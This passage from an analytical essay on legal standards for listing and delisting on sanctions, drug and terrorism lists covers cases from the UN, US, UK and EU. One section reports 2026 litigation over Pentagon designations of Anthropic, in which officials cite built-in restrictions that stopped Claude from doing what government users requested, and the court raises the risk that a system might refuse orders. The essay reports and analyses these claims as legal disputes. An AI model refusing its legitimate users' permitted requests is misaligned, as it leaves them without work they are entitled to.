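The success rate of petitions to the Ombudsperson has fallen. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) reported that 57 of the 74 petitions decided by August 2018 had been granted (77%). Subtracting those figures from the totals for March 2025 leaves 31 later petitions, of which 15 were granted. The people with the clearest cases may have applied first, and some later petitioners may have been trying again after a refusal. Reviewers may also have become stricter, or governments may have defended their listings better. The totals don't show which of these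 explanations account for the fall.

The number of petitions is more informative than the success rate. The Office accepted one new petition between late March 2024 and late March 2025, and the list contained 341 names at the end of 2025. Malanjum thought that many listed people did not know the procedure existed, and he spent part of his term trying to publicize it, especially in Southeast Asia. Organizations make up about a quarter of the list but had taken part in only 8 of the 112 petitions accepted by March 2025. One likely difficulty, according to Biersteker and van den Herik, is that the rules do not make clear who may speak for a listed organization.

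### Posts, budgets and a divided Council

An independent reviewer still depends on funding for pay and travel. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) warned that its structural and contractual arrangements did not fully guarantee its independence, although Malanjum, the Ombudsperson, said nobody had approached him about the substance of his work. He had a consultant's contract that depended on approval of the UN budget. In 2025 he reported that a cash shortage had forced him to cancel a trip to interview a petitioner and a character witness. The Committee gave him two more months, the money arrived and he made the trip. Slow translation also delayed both decisions on whether to accept petitions and the Committee's consideration of finished reports.

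Malanjum resigned on 4 March 2025 with effect from 1 October, and said he was giving early notice to avoid a gap before his successor took over. A successor was appointed in October, so the post could have been vacant for a few weeks at most. Two cases were open when he reported in March. One awaited only the Committee's decision. The other had just begun, with an information-gathering deadline of 12 July, and he told that petitioner what the resignation would mean for the case. The Office's mandate runs until June 2027, according to *S/RES/2734*, a summary by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work.

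The wait for the new Focal Point has been much longer. When Biersteker and van den Herik finished their article, almost eighteen months after the Council voted for the reform, the Secretary-General had still not appointed anyone, largely because the Council's permanent members disagreed. The journal accepted the article in January 2026.

The sanctions committees have also been short of chairs. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes a dispute over who should chair them, which centred on the committee for Iran and on whether UN sanctions against that country are legally back in force. China and Russia say the sanctions lapsed permanently in October 2025, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States disagree. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reported in August that the impasse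 had delayed decisions and that each month's Council president had been acting as caretaker since January.

The ISIL and Al-Qaida Committee continued adding names in March 2026, during this dispute. It can add a name if no member objects, but a petition to remove one needs an investigator, travel, translation into six languages and a meeting, any of which may be unavailable.

### A petition anyone may file

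The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for substances with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety for use under medical supervision. These tests are the criterion, and each scheduled drug is a list entry. The Attorney General, who has delegated the job to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), can start a proceeding to add, move or remove a drug on his own initiative, at the request of the health secretary, or on the petition of "any interested party", a very broad category.

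In May 1972 the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) asked the government to take marijuana off the schedules or move it to Schedule V, the least restrictive. The DEA's predecessor rejected the petition without a hearing, saying that an international drug treaty did not allow the change. NORML went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which sent the matter back to the agency in 1974 and again later in the decade. Hearings on the medical evidence began only in 1986. In 1988 the DEA's administrative law judge, Francis Young, recommended a move to Schedule II, which would have allowed doctors to prescribe the drug. The agency's head rejected the recommendation the following year. The appeals court asked for a better explanation and, after receiving one, upheld the refusal in 1994.

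The agency decided later petitions faster but also refused them. Jon Gettman, a former head of NORML, filed in 1995 and received a refusal in 2001. A court dismissed his challenge because he could not show that the refusal injured him personally. It held that the right Congress gave him to petition the agency did not give him a right to sue. A coalition that filed in 2002 received its refusal in 2011, and only after suing over the delay. The governors of Rhode Island and Washington petitioned in 2011, and the agency refused in 2016.

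The process that did lead to a proposed change began in October 2022, when President Joe Biden asked the health department and the Attorney General to review marijuana's classification. The health department recommended Schedule III in August 2023, and the Justice Department proposed a rule to that effect in May 2024. A hearing planned for January 2025 did not take place on schedule, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish the process quickly.

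The health department had also changed how it interpreted the criterion, though Congress had not changed the law. Since 1992, the DEA had held that a drug has an accepted medical use only if it passes a five-part test that includes adequate and well-controlled studies. In 2023 the department asked instead whether practitioners were already using marijuana widely under state medical programs, and whether there was some credible scientific support for at least one use. Marijuana advanced when officials changed the test, after petitioners had spent decades presenting new facts under the old one.

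The DEA has reason to be cautious. If it reclassified a drug whenever a petitioner produced promising studies, companies with products to sell would soon petition it, and a mistake with an addictive drug is hard to undo. As with sanctions lists, these risks justify requiring strict proof, but hardly leaving a petition unanswered for nine years or letting the agency that enforces a classification also decide whether to keep it.

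### What happens when many people ask

The obvious objection to letting anyone petition for a change is that petitions will overwhelm the people who have to answer them. The best evidence on this comes from the US Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Act lists species to protect rather than threats, but its petition procedure is much the same and has decades of data. Any interested person can ask the government to add a species to the list or remove one. The responsible agency, which for most species is the Fish and Wildlife Service, should decide within 90 days, where practicable, whether the petition contains substantial information. If it does, the agency must decide within twelve months of the filing whether the change is warranted.

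The Service said in 2011 that it had received petitions covering more than 1,230 species in four years, close to the number it had listed since the law passed. It missed deadlines, and conservation groups sued, since a missed date is easy to prove in court. In 2011 settlements with two of these groups, the Service promised decisions on 251 species that had been waiting as official candidates. In 2016 it limited each petition to a single species.

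Emily Puckett, Dylan Kesler and Noah Greenwald measured the delay in a 2016 article in *Biological Conservation*. Species that the government listed between 1974 and 2014 had waited a median of 12.1 years, compared with roughly two years under the statutory timetable. A deadline without consequences is therefore only a little better than none, though it gives petitioners a missed deadline to sue over, which the marijuana petitioners lacked.

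Critics said that the lawsuits let activists set the Service's priorities and delayed more urgent cases. Eric Biber and Berry Brosi tested a version of this complaint in the *UCLA Law Review* in 2010. They found that species listed through outside petitions or lawsuits were at least as threatened as those the Service had picked itself. Petitioners seem to have brought the Service useful knowledge along with the extra work. This weakens the assumption that a large number of petitions must mean mostly bad ones. The finding may not carry over fully to sanctions or drugs, because a biologist petitioning to protect a snail has less to gain from misleading an agency than a financier on a sanctions list does.

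### Applying to the Home Secretary

The United Kingdom lets a fairly broad group challenge a ban on an organization. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the Home Secretary can ban, or "proscribe", an organization that she believes is concerned in terrorism, once Parliament approves the order. The organization, or anyone the ban affects, can apply to have it lifted, and the Home Secretary has only 90 days to decide. If she refuses, the applicant has 42 days to appeal to the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission, a specialist tribunal that can hear secret evidence. The ban stays in force during the application and any appeal.

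Membership of a banned organization is a crime, which would deter most members from signing an application. The Act therefore bars prosecutors from using what someone says or does in these proceedings as evidence of membership or certain other offenses under it.

The Commission's best-known case concerned the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran, an exiled opposition group that the government had banned in 2001. Thirty-five members of the two Houses of Parliament applied on its behalf, which shows how useful it is to give standing to people other than the target. The Home Secretary refused the application in 2006. The Commission allowed the appeal in November 2007, the Court of Appeal declined to reopen the matter, and the ban ended in June 2008.

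Winning an appeal to the Commission does not always end a ban. In 2020 it found fault with the refusal to lift the ban on the Tamil Tigers, the separatist army that Sri Lanka defeated in 2009. The Home Secretary reconsidered and refused again, and the Commission dismissed a second appeal in 2024. Governments also lift bans for their own reasons, as the British government did in October 2025 for Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, whose leader had become president of Syria.

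Very few organizations have gone through the whole procedure, so its record is weak evidence of how many bans are out of date. Supporters of Palestine Action, a protest group the government banned in 2025, chose to challenge the ban in the ordinary courts.

### Petitions and the causes of lock-in

Petition rights do least about default retention, the cause they seem designed to address. They give someone a way to act, but they leave the work to the person with the fewest resources, who may not know that he can petition. According to the Ombudsperson's figures, successful petitions removed 15 people and no organizations between August 2018 and March 2025. That is about 2.3 names a year from a list of roughly 340, or 0.7%. At that rate, removing half the entries through petitions alone would take about a century. Entries actually leave sooner because the Committee also removes names at the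 request of states and after its own reviews. Wider standing helps, as the British parliamentarians showed, and so would a duty to tell each listed person how to apply.

A petition can force a question onto the agenda, but it cannot change how members vote, so it cannot overcome a veto on removal. The Ombudsperson's recommendations succeed because the Council changed the voting rule in 2011. The reformed Focal Point will deliver similar reports to committees that kept the old rule.

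When an agency has invested in a threat definition, who decides on a petition seems to matter more than the right to file one. The DEA, which had built enforcement around marijuana's place in Schedule I, refused every petition to move it and overruled its own judge. The Ombudsperson and the British Commission, by contrast, have no lists of their own to defend.

Petitions help most by supplying missing evidence. The UN Committee lists people without hearing from them. Malanjum observed that once someone petitions, states must answer what the petitioner says or explain why the old reasons still hold. The petition also brings an interview, a home government's file and a lawyer's argument into the record. But this knowledge stays within the single case. The reports are confidential and the Ombudsperson does not review the original listing, so the 72 successful petitions cannot be used to estimate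 how often the Committee was wrong to list someone.

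## Who has to prove what, and how closely judges look

Once someone has a right to be heard, the result depends on what each side has to prove. The burden of proof determines which side loses when there is little evidence either way. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. The standard of review is how closely a court examines an official's judgment.

Suppose a law lets a minister ban a company if she has reasonable grounds to suspect that it helps terrorists, and that this means a chance of at least 30%. Sensible people who read her file on the company put the chance anywhere between 10% and 35%. A judge who weighs the file himself and settles on 15% will lift the ban. A judge who asks only whether a sensible minister could have reached 30% will uphold it, even if his own estimate is 15%. If the file is empty, the burden of proof settles the case, so the ban ends if the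 minister has to justify it and continues if the company has to prove its innocence.

The burden of proof can also shift to the challenger after adoption. In the United States, the Secretary of State has to support the designation of a foreign terrorist organization with a written record, and the group has 30 days to challenge it in court. A group that petitions later has to provide evidence that its circumstances have changed enough to justify removal. A group that was wrongly designated from the start therefore has little evidence to offer, because its circumstances have not changed.

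### From suspicion to proof

Laws on threat lists mostly set standards well below those of a trial. The last two rows of this table are there for comparison.

| Standard | Legal wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | "reasonable grounds to suspect" | UK sanctions under a 2018 act |
| Credible basis | "reasonable and credible basis" | The UN Ombudsperson's test for ISIL and Al-Qaida entries |
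| Belief | "believes that it is concerned in terrorism" | UK bans on organizations |
| Substantiated reasons | "sufficiently solid factual basis" | EU sanctions, since a 2013 judgment |
| More likely than not | "preponderance of the evidence" | US court challenges by Guantanamo detainees |
| Clear and convincing | "clear and convincing evidence" | US detention of dangerous defendants before trial |
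| Beyond reasonable doubt | "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Criminal convictions |

A state has to give the UN Committee reasons for a listing, but no rule sets how strong those reasons must be.

The middle rows are only in rough order, because courts have not attached numbers to these phrases. But in a survey of US federal judges that C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982, the judges on average put reasonable suspicion at about 30% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90%. If officials listed only people with exactly a 30% chance of being a threat, seven in ten of those lawful entries would be wrong.

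Legislatures also change the standard. When Britain created its current system of restrictions on terrorism suspects in 2011, the Home Secretary had to reasonably believe that the person had been involved in terrorism. Parliament raised this to the balance of probabilities in 2015 and lowered it again in 2021.

### The threshold for listing

A low standard can be a sensible choice. Let p be the probability that a person is dangerous, L1 the loss from listing someone harmless, and L2 the loss from leaving a real threat off the list. Listing him has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L1, because it is a mistake only if he is harmless. Leaving him off has an expected loss of p × L2. Listing is therefore worthwhile when p × L2 is greater than (1 − p) × L1, which rearranges to:

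p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

John Kaplan, a law professor, applied the same reasoning to criminal trials in 1968. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio makes L1 ten times L2 and the threshold 91%, close to the figure the judges gave for reasonable doubt.

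Threat lists usually reverse the ratio, treating the loss from missing a dangerous person (L2) as greater than the loss from listing a harmless one (L1). If L2 is 99 times L1, the threshold for listing someone is a 1% chance that they are dangerous. Suppose officials list a thousand people who each have a 2% chance of being dangerous. Listing the roughly 980 who are harmless causes a loss of 980 times L1, but leaving off the other 20 would have caused a loss of 1,980 times L1. By this reasoning, the list is worth having even though about 98% of the people on it are harmless.

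Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) attributes a more extreme version to Vice President Dick Cheney. He reportedly said in late 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. The formula can justify acting on a 1% chance, but an official who treats 1% as certainty ignores the harm of responding in the other 99% of cases, when the threat isn't real.

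A claim that the threat is existential makes L2 enormous. If L2 is a million times L1, the threshold is about one in a million, and it approaches zero as L2 grows. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million suspicion from a one-in-a-billion one, so evidence about the person hardly matters and the decision depends on how large a loss the designator claims. Securitization has the same effect, since once an audience accepts that survival is at stake, almost any entry can meet the threshold.

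### Keeping the threshold above zero

One correction is to count how long a wrongful listing lasts. Suppose missing a threat does as much harm as wrongly listing an organization for 990 years. If a listing has a 50% chance of removal each year, a wrongful one lasts two years on average, and listing is justified when the probability that the organization is a threat exceeds 2/992, or 0.2%. If the yearly chance is 1%, a wrongful listing lasts 100 years on average, and the threshold rises to 100/1,090, or about 9%. An authority whose listings are hard to remove should therefore need much better evidence to make them.

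An entry's permanence justifies a higher threshold of proof only if the danger passes before the entry does. If the danger lasts just as long, missing a real threat also does more harm over time, and the threshold hardly changes. Permanence also makes little difference when the claimed loss is a million times larger than the harm from a wrongful listing, unless the listing could do lasting damage on a similar scale.

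A legislature can also set a higher standard for keeping an entry than for making it. Under Britain's Terrorist Asset-Freezing Act 2010, the Treasury could freeze a person's assets for up to 30 days on reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism, but needed reasonable belief to keep them frozen for longer. The powers that replaced the act after Britain left the European Union require only reasonable grounds to suspect.

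The argument for raising the standard of proof the longer a group stays listed is that officials have had time to investigate, so a lack of evidence suggests that the group is not dangerous. Suppose officials list a group when its chance of being dangerous is 5%, then run an investigation that would find proof 80% of the time if the group were dangerous. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But sanctions may have suppressed the activity that investigators look for, which would make a lack of evidence less informative. A fair rule would therefore ask for evidence of intentions, money or contacts, which sanctions do not always remove, without requiring evidence of recent attacks.

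Another option is to cap the loss a designator may claim. If that loss, L2, can never count for more than 19 times L1, the threshold never falls below 5%. A cap is crude, because it would give a nuclear plot the same weight as a much smaller one. But designators have reasons to exaggerate, and nobody can check a claim about a catastrophe that has never happened. A cap seems most defensible for routine listings, with a slower procedure and a fuller hearing when a designator claims a larger loss.

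The designator should also count only the loss the listing would prevent. If a listing has a 5% chance of stopping a dangerous group, a loss of 99 times L1 counts as only 4.95 times L1, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 17%. Officials who say a threat is existential often skip this step, although freezing a bank account may do very little to reduce the threat.

### What the Kadi judgments required

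The European Union's highest court faced a sanctions list entry with no evidence behind it in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN listed him in October 2001, and within days the EU copied the entry into its own law and froze his assets. He sued, and in 2005 the EU's lower court ruled against him, reasoning that it had almost no power to question a Security Council decision.

The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. It held that EU courts must review, in principle fully, whether all EU measures respect fundamental rights, even when a measure carries out a UN resolution. The authorities had told Kadi nothing about the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself and the judges had nothing to review. The Court annulled the freeze but left it in place for up to three months so that the authorities could correct the fault.

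The European Commission then obtained a summary of reasons from the UN, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again that November. He sued again and won in 2010. The Commission, the EU's Council and the United Kingdom appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals on 18 July 2013.

The 2013 judgment states most clearly who has to prove what. The authorities must give the listed person reasons specific enough to answer, hear his answer, and examine whether it undermines them. If he disputes the reasons in court, the authorities have to show that they are well founded, and he does not have to disprove them. The judges check the facts themselves, and a single substantiated reason can be enough to support the listing. In Kadi's case most of the reasons were specific enough, but he denied them in detail and the authorities offered no evidence to support them.

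The judgments could remove only the EU's entry. Kadi stayed on the UN list until 5 October 2012, when he was removed through the Ombudsperson's procedure. But the EU cases put pressure on the Security Council, because European governments could not keep obeying UN listings if their own courts might annul the matching EU entries. In June 2008, after an adviser to the Court had sided with Kadi, the Council told its Committee to publish a summary of reasons for each entry. It created the Ombudsperson's office in 2009.

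Critics objected that a regional court had made itself a judge of the Security Council. They also complained that, in practice, the EU had to defend a case another government had made, often with intelligence that government would not share. But a government that copies a sanctions entry without seeing the evidence is relying entirely on someone else's judgment, and the Kadi rulings gave it a reason to ask for the evidence first.

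### One company, two statutes

In 2026, two American courts reached opposite results on supply chain designations of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

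On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and formal designations under two statutes followed within a week.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
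| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Alternatives | Secretary must find that no less intrusive measures are reasonably available | Same |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

Both definitions begin with "the risk that" someone may act, and neither sets a minimum probability. The limits on the Secretary therefore come mostly from how the definitions describe the act and the person behind it.

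The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He also wrote that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology in an active operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the case without alleging bad intent, arguing that a vendor that can withhold or change critical technology creates an operational risk and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public.

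Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. She read the definition as covering covert acts and hacks, not an openly stated position on contract terms. The government took the company's public criticism and one executive's question about an operation as signs that Anthropic might turn to sabotage. Lin found no basis for that inference "even according maximum deference".

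The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access or change a model once the military has deployed it, and that the department and its contractors test each new model first. Judge Lin also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. She noted that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned § 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the designation. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing things government users requested. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.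 According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared a critical defense system might "fail to engage" as expected.

The majority saw no need to find a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports the judges' reasoning that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, and that what matters is what a supplier does to a product's function. They thought § 3252 did imply hostility, since it refers to an adversary. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", and myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes them as having "no quarrel" with the California result.

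Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, applying the traditional rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. After "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she argued, "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. On the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction that officials dislike. The majority answered that a commander whose system refuses an order faces the same danger whatever the supplier's reasons.

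In the threshold formula, p is the probability of a different event under each statute. Under § 3252 it is the probability that an adversary will subvert a system, and Judge Lin found no evidence for that. Under the majority's reading of § 4713 it is the probability that the supplier will control what its product does. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called this a "certainty". The evidence about Anthropic had hardly changed. A broader criterion can thus have the same effect as a lower standard of proof, and a legislature that raises the standard but leaves the criterion vague may achieve very little.

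The statutes' wording explains less about the other disagreements. Both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Judge Lin saw only boilerplate supporting that finding, so she inferred that the Secretary had not really considered alternatives. The D.C. majority accepted his preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

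The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the department's willingness to keep dealing with the company. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Judge Lin took the email as a sign that Michael did not really fear sabotage. The D.C. majority noted that the department had pursued the relationship through years of Anthropic's public advocacy, which suggested that it had acted because of the contract dispute, not to punish the company for its views.

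Judge Lin tested whether the stated reasons matched the government's conduct, while the D.C. majority asked whether the Secretary's fear was reasonable. Part of this difference was visible in April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess the Secretary at all.

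The final opinion described a possible grave loss on both sides, since an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation and an unconstrained one might pick the wrong targets for lethal force. When a mistake in either direction could be catastrophic, the formula no longer lowers the threshold toward zero. The majority did not try to estimate either risk, and held that the President and the Secretary must balance them. That is a respectable view of who should decide in a democracy, but it leaves the person affected with few grounds for argument.

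Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the panel turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, and that the Secretary did not give it the notice it was owed. Foretek (2026) reported that on 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance.

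Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The California ruling also rests on a different statute, whatever the full court decides.

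Until then the § 4713 designation remains in force. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government only had to win once. A body with two overlapping designation powers can lose under one and keep most of the practical effect under the other, so the listed company has to defeat both.

### The ban on Palestine Action

The British litigation over Palestine Action is a clearer test of the standard of review, because two courts examined the same ban under the same law. The group damaged the property of companies it linked to Israel's military. The government banned it in July 2025, with Parliament's approval, shortly after activists broke into an air force base and sprayed paint on two aircraft. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, terrorism includes serious damage to property that is meant both to influence the government or intimidate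 the public and to advance a political cause. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, said that the group's attacks had become more frequent and severe, and that its members had shown they were willing to use violence.

Huda Ammori, a co-founder of the group, challenged the ban, and the High Court ruled it unlawful in February 2026. The judges accepted that a small number of the group's actions met the legal definition of terrorism. But they thought ordinary criminal law could deal with these and the group's other offenses, and that the terrorist acts had not reached a scale or persistence that justified a ban. They found that the ban interfered disproportionately with free speech and assembly, and that the Home Secretary had not followed her own policy on when to use the power.

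The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 15 June 2026, holding that the minister was owed more latitude. There is a serious argument for this, since a Home Secretary receives intelligence advice, answers to Parliament, and takes the blame if a group she left alone later kills someone. Judges see one case at a time and have no particular skill in predicting how a campaign will escalate. But the question in the High Court was mainly about proportionality, and judges weigh interferences with speech against public aims in many other areas of law. A minister also has an obvious interest in how her own decision turns out.

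The disagreement was over how far judges should defer to the minister on whether the ban's harm, L1 in the formula, was worth accepting. The harm of such a ban extends far beyond the listed group because publicly supporting a banned organization is a crime. Police made more than 3,300 arrests, most of them of people holding placards.

The ban stayed in force, including during the four months between the two judgments, when the only court to have ruled on its legality had found it unlawful. The government had reason to ask for this, because lifting a ban and then restoring it would confuse the public and the police, and the group could take advantage of the gap. But the people arrested in the meantime bore the burden of the judges' uncertainty. The only domestic court above the Court of Appeal is the Supreme Court, which hears a case like this only with permission.

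### Burdens of proof and the causes of lock-in

Placing the burden of proof on the designator does not by itself stop entries from staying on a list by default. The designator has to justify an entry only when someone demands it, and most listed people never do. Kadi did, but he had the money and lawyers for nearly twelve years of litigation. The American rule on terrorist organizations makes the problem worse, because a group has to challenge its listing and also prove that something has changed.

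Courts are much more useful against a removal veto, because a judge can annul an entry without the consent of the committee or minister who wants to keep it. But the EU judges could not change the UN list, and when a court annuls an entry for a procedural fault, the designator can make it again with better paperwork, as the Commission did with Kadi within three months.

American courts often send a flawed designation back to officials without cancelling it, so a listed party can win its case and stay on the list. Judge Lin distinguished three such D.C. Circuit cases, two about Iranian opposition groups and one about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, in which the court had found only procedural errors. One of the Iranian groups, the People's Mojahedin, won its ruling in 2010 but came off the American list only in 2012, four years after the British ban ended.

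Deference makes the problem of sunk investment worse, because the longer an agency has worked with a definition, the more expertise it can claim and the more weight judges may give its view. Compliance also goes ahead while the courts deliberate. In early March the Pentagon ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled on § 4713. A second article in the National Law Review advises contractors to treat the order as binding unless a court or agency changes it. The earlier article predicts that some contractors will drop the company's products altogether because they cannot tell how far the ban reaches. A firm that has rebuilt its software around another supplier has little reason to switch back, even if Anthropic wins.

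Missing evidence is the cause that a burden of proof addresses most directly, because the burden determines which side loses when evidence is missing. The group in the earlier example was still 45% likely to be dangerous after ten quiet years under sanctions. It comes off the list if the designator has to show that the danger is more likely than not, and stays on if reasonable suspicion is enough. If the group has to prove that it is harmless, it stays on at almost any probability of danger, because quiet years are the only evidence it can offer.

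Secret evidence lets a government meet its burden of proof with material the other side cannot answer. In American cases on terrorist organizations, the government can show classified material to the judges alone. British courts use security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to argue against such material. In 2009 the House of Lords held that a person under a control order, an earlier form of restriction on terrorism suspects, must still be told enough about the allegations to instruct those advocates.

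The Kadi judgment of 2013 went further on secret evidence. The EU authorities may withhold evidence from the judges, but the judges must then decide on what they have seen and reject any reason it does not support. If the judges see material that the listed person cannot, they must consider how much his inability to answer it reduces its value. As a result, a person will sometimes come off the list even though the full file would have kept him on it, because a government would rather lose the listing than expose an informant.

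## Expiry dates and voting rules

Nobody brings a petition or lawsuit against most entries on a threat list, so what happens to them depends on the defaults. An expiry date determines the result if nobody acts, and a voting rule settles disagreements among committee members.

### Fifteen members and one name

The UN's ISIL and Al-Qaida Committee has fifteen members and normally decides by consensus. If each member independently had a 90% chance of favoring a name's removal, all fifteen would agree about 21% of the time (0.9^15). Removal would usually fail, even though an average of 13.5 members would favor it.

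Under reverse consensus, the name stays only if all fifteen oppose removal, which has a probability of 0.1^15, or one in a quadrillion. The World Trade Organization has used the same rule since 1995 for rulings in trade disputes, which take effect unless every member, including the winner, objects. Under the earlier system, the losing country could block a ruling alone.

Real members don't decide independently. They rely on intelligence from the same few governments, and allies tend to vote together. The results change if members form blocs that always agree, with each bloc still favoring removal 90% of the time:

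| How members vote | Removal succeeds under consensus | Name stays under reverse consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen independent members | 21% | One in a quadrillion |
| Five blocs of three | 59% | 1 in 100,000 |
| One bloc of fifteen | 90% | 10% |

The voting rule matters less the more the members think alike, and most when one or two hold out against the rest, which is how removals are usually vetoed. If the government that proposed a name always refuses to remove it, the name can never be removed by consensus. Under reverse consensus, that government has to persuade all fourteen other members to keep the name.

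### The exact UN rule

When the Ombudsperson recommends removal, UN Security Council resolution 2734 (June 2024) ends the sanctions 60 days after the Committee finishes considering the report, unless the Committee decides by consensus within that time to keep them. Committee members can also agree to shorten the period.

Lionel Dumont's name came off the list 60 days after the Ombudsperson presented the report, so his case seems to have followed this timetable exactly. When the Committee removed Yassine Chekkouri in August 2024, the UN Security Council (2024) announced only that the Committee had finished considering his request and the Ombudsperson's report. A government that dislikes a removal can let the time run out without voting for it, which is probably easier to defend at home.

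An exception makes the rule weaker than the arithmetic suggests. If the members disagree, any one of them can have the Chair refer the case to the full Security Council, which has 60 days to decide. The sanctions stay in force until it does. The same fifteen states sit on the Council, but its resolutions need nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. If removal needs a resolution, it has about a 59% chance in the independent example, the probability that none of the five opposes it. If keeping the name needs one, removal is almost certain. The text doesn't make clear which applies when the Council is deadlocked, so a permanent member may have a veto over removal that the ten elected members lack.

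The voting rule also depends on who asks for the removal:

| Source of the request | Result if members disagree |
|---|---|
| Ombudsperson recommends removal | Name comes off after 60 days unless a member has the case referred to the Council |
| All the states that proposed the listing ask for removal | Same |
| Any other state asks for removal | Name stays |
| Chair proposes removal after a review | Name stays |

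The Committee also reviews entries on a cycle. Each year its expert Monitoring Team lists entries for people reported dead, organizations that have ceased to exist, and names nobody has reviewed for three years. The Committee must then consider whether those entries are still appropriate. With 341 names on the list, a three-year cycle means about 114 reviews a year, while the Ombudsperson accepted one new petition in the year to March 2025. But names still stay on the list by default. If no government has answered the Committee's questions about an entry after three years, the Chair may propose removing it, and a single objection keeps it on the list.

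The Council gave the Ombudsperson's office and the Monitoring Team mandates of 36 months each. It set no expiry date for the sanctions, and promised only to review them within 36 months "with a view to their possible further strengthening". If the Council cannot agree to renew the mandates in 2027, the sanctions will continue and the office that recommends removals will close. Something similar happened with North Korea in March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. The sanctions, which have no expiry date, stayed in force.

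When the measure itself has an expiry date, a veto can end it rather than block its removal. The UN sanctions on Mali had to be renewed every year, and they ended in August 2023 because Russia vetoed the renewal, although thirteen members voted for it. Russia had its own reasons for the veto, since the sanctions experts had been reporting on its mercenaries in Mali.

The Council has also used a reversed vote to bring sanctions back. Under its 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear program, the old sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a single permanent member could restore them with a veto. A dispute over whether this procedure worked has left the sanctions committees without chairs.

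### The American list, before and after 2004

When Congress created the US list of foreign terrorist organizations in 1996, a designation lapsed after two years unless the Secretary of State renewed it for another two by finding that the circumstances behind it still existed. A law of 17 December 2004 replaced this two-year limit with designations that last until the Secretary or Congress revokes them or a court sets them aside, according to amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Aliens and Nationality*. A group can now petition for revocation two years after its designation. If five years pass without a review prompted by a petition, the Secretary must conduct one, and no court can examine the result.

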